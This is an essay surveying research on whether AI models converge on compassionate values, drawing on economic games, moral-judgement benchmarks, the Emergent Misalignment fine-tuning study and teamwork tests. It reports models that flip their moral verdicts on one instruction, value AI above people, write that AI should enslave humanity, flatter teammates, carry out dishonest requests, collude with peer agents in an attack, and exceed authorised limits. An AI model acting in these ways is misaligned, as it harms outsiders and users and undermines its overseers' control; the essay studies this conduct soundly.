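Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, ran a larger test and think their results challenge the orthogonality thesis. They had a language model recall 824 works, mostly science fiction, and describe moments when a machine had to decide what to do, along with good and bad options. Three people judged 264 of these options, which came from six works including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The researchers asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro whether each option was desirable. When the human judges all agreed,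 the model agreed with them 79.4 per cent of the time. Agreement reached 95.8 per cent at best when the model had a list of rules and only had to say whether an option broke them. The fictional machines' own decisions matched human judgement only 21.2 per cent of the time.

Sermanet and colleagues conclude that common sense comes naturally with general intelligence, so an AI that misread its instructions as badly as the paperclip maximiser would be unlikely to become very powerful. They may well be right about misreading, but Bostrom's maximiser could understand exactly what its makers meant and still prefer paperclips. The good behaviour of one model also doesn't show that such a mind is impossible.

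Another of their results supports the thesis. To test how well the rules withstood tampering, they told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad. With no rules to follow, it then agreed with the human judges only 23.3 per cent of the time, when random guessing would have scored about 50. It couldn't have got three-quarters of the answers wrong by accident, so it must still have recognised most of the right ones, and a single instruction was enough to reverse its verdicts.

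Models' moral judgements also differ systematically from ours. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, cites an experiment on *omission bias*, the tendency to judge harm more leniently when it is caused by doing nothing. The bias was 45 percentage points in the models and 5 in people, and the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant had strengthened it. An assistant with this bias might answer questions about cruelty flawlessly and still advise the hotel manager to stay at his desk.

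### Sounding compassionate

Dariya Ovsyannikova, Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and Michael Inzlicht (2025) compared compassionate replies from AI and people in four experiments with 556 participants. Participants read descriptions of good and bad personal experiences, then replies to them. They preferred the AI's replies and rated them more compassionate, even when the human replies came from expert crisis responders and even when participants knew who had written what.

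Writing such a reply takes cognitive empathy and skill in choosing words, and someone who is awake and miserable at three in the morning may be grateful to receive it.

But the participants were judging messages addressed to other people, and the writers did not have to do anything more after writing them. A crisis responder at the end of a long shift might write a clumsy message and then stay on the phone for two hours. A test for compassion has to require the model to act or give it something to lose.

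### Sharing points in games

Games are a slightly stronger test, because a generous player gives up points. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a *public goods game*, in which each of four players gets 100 points to keep or put into a group project. The project doubles all contributions and splits the total equally. A player who contributes her 100 points gets 50 of them back, and each of the other three gains 50. If everyone contributes, they all finish with 200 points instead of 100, but each player would do better by keeping her points while the others contributed.

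They also used a two-player prisoner's dilemma and a *dictator game*, in which one player has 100 points and decides how many to give to a partner who has none. They tested four ordinary models, each paired with a reasoning version from the same developer, and ran each game 100 times. The figure before each arrow is for the ordinary model, and the figure after it is for the reasoning version.

| Models | Contributed in the public goods game | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Average gift in the dictator game |
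|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 (OpenAI) | 96% → 20% | 95% → 16% | 50 → 42 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking (Google) | 100% → 2% | 96% → 3% | 47 → 30 points |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 23% → 0% | 3% → 0% | 49 → 28 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → the same with extended thinking (Anthropic) | 99% → 93% | 100% → 96% | 41 → 32 points |

The reasoning version shared less in every case, though the size of the drop varied enormously. Li and Shirado produced a similar drop within one model. When they had GPT-4o write out 15 steps of reasoning before it chose, it contributed 33 per cent of the time instead of 96. They also put o1 and GPT-4o into groups that played for ten rounds. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners because it benefited from their contributions while giving less itself. But all-GPT-4o groups earned about five times as much as all-o1 groups.

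Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found much the same in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and each copy received 20 tokens per round. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6 before sharing them out. Each round, players could also join a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish one another. Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary model made by Meta, contributed an average of 18.7 tokens a round, slightly more than the 18.3 that people had contributed in an earlier experiment. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed an average of 5.4, and gave a quarter of its tokens or less in 69 per cent of its decisions.

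These results fit poorly with Singer's expectation that reasoning widens concern. They resemble a disputed finding that people who decide quickly in such games give more than those who take their time. Li and Shirado took the title of their paper from that finding.

### Selfishness or a reading of the task

Selfishness is not the only explanation, because a model given only a points table may treat maximising its score as the goal, just as a generous person tries to win at Monopoly. Li and Shirado's instructions stated the payoffs but gave the players no goal, and described everything else, including future interaction, as uncertain. When the researchers had GPT-4o divide the problem into steps, one of its steps was to ensure self-interest, although nobody had told it to.

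The dictator game supports this explanation. A purely selfish player would give nothing in it, because the partner cannot respond. DeepSeek R1 never contributed to the group project in 100 attempts, yet in the dictator game it gave away an average of 28 of its 100 points. The o1 model gave nothing 16 per cent of the time and an average of 50 points the rest of the time. Perhaps these models treated the group project as a strategy puzzle and the dictator game as a question about fairness.

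Generous play can also come from a misunderstanding. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues quote a Llama model that gave all 20 tokens to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". But with all seven players in one group, each token a player contributes returns only about 0.23 tokens to that player (1.6 divided by 7). Contributing could still have been profitable if the others rewarded it, which Llama also mentioned, but its main reason was wrong. Giving the tokens helped the other players, but a model that gives to increase its own payoff is not acting out of compassion.

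Other models may cooperate because the game resembles something they have seen. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested small Qwen 2.5 models in a ten-round public goods game. People usually contribute less over the rounds, but these models kept their contributions steady or raised them. They contributed more when the game had no fixed end, yet they didn't cut their contributions in the last round even when told which round it was. Teo concludes that they were retrieving a response that suited the type of game, without working out what their own position required.

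More reasoning sometimes came with more sharing. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o3-mini from low to medium to high, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. This is weak evidence, because they could afford only one run at the highest setting, and the players in that run switched between giving a lot and giving almost nothing.

Li and Shirado's results therefore do not show that reasoning makes a model greedy. But it may not matter to other people whether a model is greedy or has misunderstood the situation. If an AI agent negotiating a fishing quota mistakes the negotiation for a puzzle about maximising its catch, the fish will disappear just as quickly as if it were greedy.

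### Newer models in the same kinds of game

The models in those experiments are old by the standards of late 2026, and the drop in cooperation has not simply continued in newer ones. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play a 20-round prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. The older, non-reasoning models' cooperation rates ranged from about 43 per cent (GPT-4o) to 57 per cent (Claude 3.5). The newer reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, all cooperated between 52 and 57 per cent of the time.

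The newer models were much more discriminating than these averages suggest. They cooperated 91 per cent of the time with a generous partner and 18 per cent of the time with one that exploited them. They also understood the game better. In a *harmony game*, cooperating is best for each player whatever the other does, so even a completely selfish player should cooperate. The newer models always did, but the older ones did so only about 60 per cent of the time. A low cooperation rate in an older model may therefore have been partly due to confusion.

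As de Melo and colleagues point out, the two groups of models also differ in training and size, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) comes closer to doing so, because it gave the same models the same 285 prompts and varied only the amount of reasoning. With more reasoning, several models became less inclined to prioritize protecting a particular subject, but there was no general pattern.

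Affonso tested many more models, 25 from seven developers, in 38 games. The models were fairly alike in strategic skill, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. Cooperation fell from 50 to 1.5 per cent across successive small OpenAI models but rose from 8 to 57 per cent across successive versions of Google's Gemini Flash.

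If intelligence produced concern for others, we would not expect two companies' models to move in opposite directions as they improved. Affonso also found that the larger models from Anthropic and OpenAI cooperated more than the smaller ones, which fits value convergence better, but the larger and smaller models were not tested in the same way. Most of the smaller models played against one another as well as against fixed strategies, while the largest played only against fixed strategies and only once in each condition. Many models cheat when their partner cheats, so the smaller ones may have cooperated less partly because their partners cheated more.

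The last round is the most revealing because nobody can punish a player for cheating in it. In Affonso's ten-round games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for people in similar experiments. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth. Kant's intelligent devils would behave as Gemini did, and nobody could have told from its choices in the first nine rounds that it would stop cooperating.

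Claude behaves more like someone who values fairness for its own sake, although Affonso allows that the model may simply not have applied the reasoning about final rounds. De Melo and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated with generous partners in the last round and that GPT-5.2 never did. But in their experiment, Gemini 3 always cooperated in the last round with a generous partner who had a good reputation, so its behaviour there seems to depend on the set-up.

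A person who gives up 100 points in a laboratory usually loses some money, but the models in these games had no use for their points. The games show which choice a model makes when someone describes a conflict of interest to it. We can't assume that it would choose the same way if being generous meant failing at a task it had been trained to complete.

### Do capable models come to share values?

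Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) looked for values more directly in *Utility Engineering*. They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then calculated how well a single scale of value could explain each model's choices. On such a scale, a model that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. More capable models chose more consistently in this sense, and their scales were more alike.

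The models' values appeared to converge, but not on anything obviously humane. Some models seemed to value lives in certain countries far more than lives in others, and some seemed to value AI systems above some people. If these measurements are right, greater ability made the models' preferences more orderly but not kinder.

Researchers have questioned whether the measurements are accurate. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that models' answers to questions about values varied a great deal with the format of the question. A model forced to choose between saving a Norwegian and saving a Kenyan must favour one, even if it would otherwise have said that both lives matter equally. Tests that use games have the same weakness. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) warns that small changes in wording may alter models' decisions unpredictably.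 In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), reasoning models gave away more in a dictator game under conditions meant to evoke sadness than under neutral ones.

Even stable agreement between models would be poor evidence that intelligence leads to particular values, because the models are not independent. Developers train them on much of the same writing, often including text from other models, and hire people to rate their answers by similar standards. The models could therefore agree because of their shared training rather than their intelligence. Biologists comparing crows and apes also have to account for common ancestry, but the language models' common source, the internet, is far more recent.

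Larger models could also become more alike just by learning their shared training text more accurately. To rule this out, researchers would have to train models on separate texts expressing different values, and see whether the models' values converged as they became more capable. Affonso's results give some idea of what to expect. The models were similar in the strategic skills they could all have learned from shared text, but differed widely in cooperation. Affonso attributes that difference to each company's later training.

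### Changing conduct without much loss of ability

Developers can also change how a model behaves without making it much less intelligent. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) showed this by accident in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying insecure code without saying so, then asked it questions unrelated to code. It gave hostile or harmful answers to a selected set of these questions about 20 per cent of the time, and sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave almost no such answers.

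The flawed code alone did not cause the change. In another version of the training, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the resulting model behaved normally. Apparently the first model had learned something about what kind of assistant would deceive its users, and acted like that assistant in other situations.

The retrained model could still write programs and hold a fluent conversation. This is good evidence that, in current systems, considerate conduct is not hard to remove without also removing intelligence. It counts against Railton's suggestion about ethical and intellectual abilities.

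However, the experiment also shows that a language model differs from the boat program in the flooded port, whose values a programmer could change one at a time. Training a language model to do one kind of harm changed its answers about many other kinds. Good behaviour might spread in the same way, so that a model trained to be honest about faulty code would also become gentler with a frightened user. That would help developers, but they would have to supply the good examples.

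### Conduct at work

Testing whether a model is considerate while it works is harder, because the model has to notice that someone needs something while doing its own task. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The study adapted 240 tasks from aviation reports, medical cases, coding problems and other sources, and placed each model in a small team where one teammate followed a script that created a problem. For example, a colleague who knew an important fact might become upset and withdraw from the discussion, or press the team to take a dangerous shortcut.

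The researchers scored a model only on tasks it could complete alone when it had all the facts, in order to separate its conduct as a teammate from its general ability. For most tasks, a program checked whether the team had reached the right result, so kind words alone were not enough to score well. The table gives average scores for five flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and for seven *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. The open-weight models are generally less capable.

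| Situation | Five flagship models | Seven open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| An upset colleague withdraws | 45 | 9 |
| Somebody or something needs attention, but nobody asks | 73 | 16 |
| A teammate pushes for an unsafe shortcut | 96 | 75 |
| A teammate hides or falsifies a result | 100 | 78 |
| A teammate on the same side insists on a bad deal | 16 | 25 |

These results are the most favourable to value convergence among the tests described here. The more capable group behaved better in every situation but one, and the difference was greatest where a model had to respond to an unstated need.

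However, a weak model that ignored a struggling colleague may not have realised that he was struggling. Completing the task alone did not show that a model could recognise an unspoken need, because it was given all the facts. The flagship models probably also received more training to be pleasant and reliable assistants. Ability does not explain all the variation in overall scores, because models with nearly the same general capability differed by up to 11 points, and higher reasoning effort added at most 5.7.

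A high score for handling an upset colleague doesn't prove concern for him either. In these tasks he knows something the team needs, so even a model with no interest in his feelings would have a reason to comfort him, as the swindler has a reason to comfort the widower. Researchers could change one detail, as they have with rats and marmosets, so that the colleague has nothing useful to offer. If the model still stopped to help, and did so when helping took time away from its own task, that would be better evidence of compassion.

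The flagship models did worst with the teammate who insisted on a bad deal. They reached the best outcome for the team in only 14 per cent of these conflicts, often because they gave in. They may have done so to please the teammate, much as a chatbot flatters its user. Giving in could easily be mistaken for kindness, but it left the other members of the team worse off.

A model may be similarly obliging towards the person who gives it instructions. Affonso cites experiments by Nils Köbis and colleagues in which language-model agents carried out dishonest requests 79 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for human agents. The flagship models in the teamwork tests almost always refused unsafe shortcuts proposed by a teammate. Those models are newer, so better training may explain the difference, but models may also refuse a teammate more readily than the person they work for.

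Each of Wu and colleagues' tasks lasted only three to eight rounds of conversation, and events outside such short tests have been less reassuring. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test joined an attack on another company. The evaluation group METR attributed this partly to "a general inclination to help their 'peers'". If METR is right, the agents helped one another and harmed outsiders, as chimpanzees do when they patrol a border. Training an agent to be a good teammate therefore won't protect people outside its team.

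Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Exceeding its authority does not show that a system lacks compassion, since a nurse might break a rule to ease a patient's pain. But OpenAI evidently did not expect greater capability alone to solve the problem. Capable systems can help if people direct them to work on it. In August 2026, Anthropic described automated researchers that, working towards a goal set by people, had reduced alignment failures, or cases where an AI behaves in ways its developers did not intend.
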